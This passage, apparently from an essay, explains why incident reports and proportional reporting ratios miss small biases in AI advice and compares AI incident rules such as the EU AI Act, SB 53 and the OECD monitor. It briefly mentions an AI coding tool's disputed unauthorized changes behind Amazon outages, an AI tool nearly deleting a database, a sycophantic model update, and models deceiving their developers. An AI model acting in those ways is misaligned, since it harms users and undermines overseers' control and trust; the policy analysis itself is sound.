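The PRR is 3 in both cases. In the first, model X produced fewer low-budget complaints per use than the other models, and looked worse only because it produced even fewer complaints of other kinds. In the second, it produced about seven times as many low-budget complaints per use as the other models. OpenAI did not face this uncertainty when it traced the goblins, because it could count responses as well as mentions.

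The regulator's test would not detect a small tilt even if every firm reported every failure. Suppose the model raises the failure rate of projects from 10 to 11 percent, and there are ten other complaints per 100 projects with or without it. Failures would then make up 11 of every 21 reports about projects that used the model and 10 of every 20 about projects that didn't, which gives a PRR of about 1.05. Even if other complaints were far more common in both groups, the PRR could not rise above 1.1.

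Real reporting would be worse, because people tend not to report what they already expect. Heart attacks are common among older patients, so a doctor who saw one in a patient taking the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, had little reason to suspect the drug. A randomized trial designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel established the risk in 2004. Patients who took it had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 years of use, compared with 0.78 among those who took a placebo. The risk had nearly doubled, a much larger change than a rise from 10 to 11 percent. Merck, the manufacturer, then withdrew the drug.

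The method also needs other products to compare with. If every model gives budgets that are too low, low budgets will make up about the same share of complaints about each one, and the PRR will be close to 1.

### What AI incident rules collect

Laws and registers for AI incidents mostly collect serious events one at a time:

| Rule or register | Who reports | What qualifies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
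| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider, to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after a theft of the model or a loss of control over it; some cases in which the model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
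| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models, to the state | A similar list of critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, because software collects news reports | Actual or plausible harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | None |

A tilt towards low investment budgets would almost certainly not qualify under the American laws. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A tilt that cost 10,000 firms $200,000 each would do $2 billion of harm, but that harm would be mostly lost profits, spread across thousands of separate decisions. OpenAI's sycophantic update would probably not have qualified either, unless it had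 led to one of the listed harms.

The EU's rule is broader because it covers breaches of fundamental rights and harm that a system causes indirectly. If a hiring model slightly favoured men across thousands of applications, this could count as a serious incident, since the Act treats many hiring systems as high-risk. A model that advises on investment budgets would not normally count as high-risk.

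Even for a high-risk system, the provider's duty to report begins once it has established a causal link to the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Much of the tracing must therefore happen before the authority receives a report. A small bias is unlikely to be the cause of any particular failure, so a provider that examined failures one at a time might never report any of them. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. This gives providers a better chance of finding a small bias, if the firms using the system share their results.

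The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident broadly enough to include a "series of events" that indirectly harms property or communities. In principle, thousands of slightly low budgets might fit, but the OECD's monitor can find only what news outlets report. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models classify events as incidents or as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The monitor normally collects articles for up to four days after an event, but a tilt in three-year investments has no obvious start date.

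The monitor's entries on Amazon show why a register built from news cannot settle a disputed cause. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* states that poorly reviewed AI-generated code disrupted both the online shop and AWS. Amazon denies both points, but the summary omits this. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* includes Amazon's explanation of user error but describes Kiro's changes as unauthorized, while the Financial Times's sources said engineers had allowed them. AI generated both summaries. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the articles and that the entries do not represent its official views.

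An investigator who counted such entries could easily mistake media attention for risk, because a famous company's outage may produce dozens of articles while a small firm's failure may produce none. If the models that classify the articles are all biased toward naming AI as the cause, they could also repeat the same error across many entries.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. Its common reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, which OECD staff chose from an initial list of 88. Using the same categories everywhere would make it easier to group reports by model or type of harm. But a form filled in after an incident cannot show how many uneventful decisions the same model influenced, so the developer or the firms would have to report that number separately.

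Near-miss reports would help with some faults that have not yet done serious harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers near misses and voluntary channels as well as mandatory reports. It also treats learning from reports as part of the design, because collecting them achieves little if nobody analyses them. But a near miss can be reported only if someone notices it, as when an engineer stops an AI tool just before it deletes a database.

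The EU already requires medical device manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could significantly affect a device's balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers must specify in advance how they will measure the increase and over what period. A similar rule for AI models could cover a rise in the project failure rate from 10 to 11 percent. To apply it, the developer would need to know how many projects its model had advised on and how they turned out years later, but most of that information is in the records of the firms that used the model.
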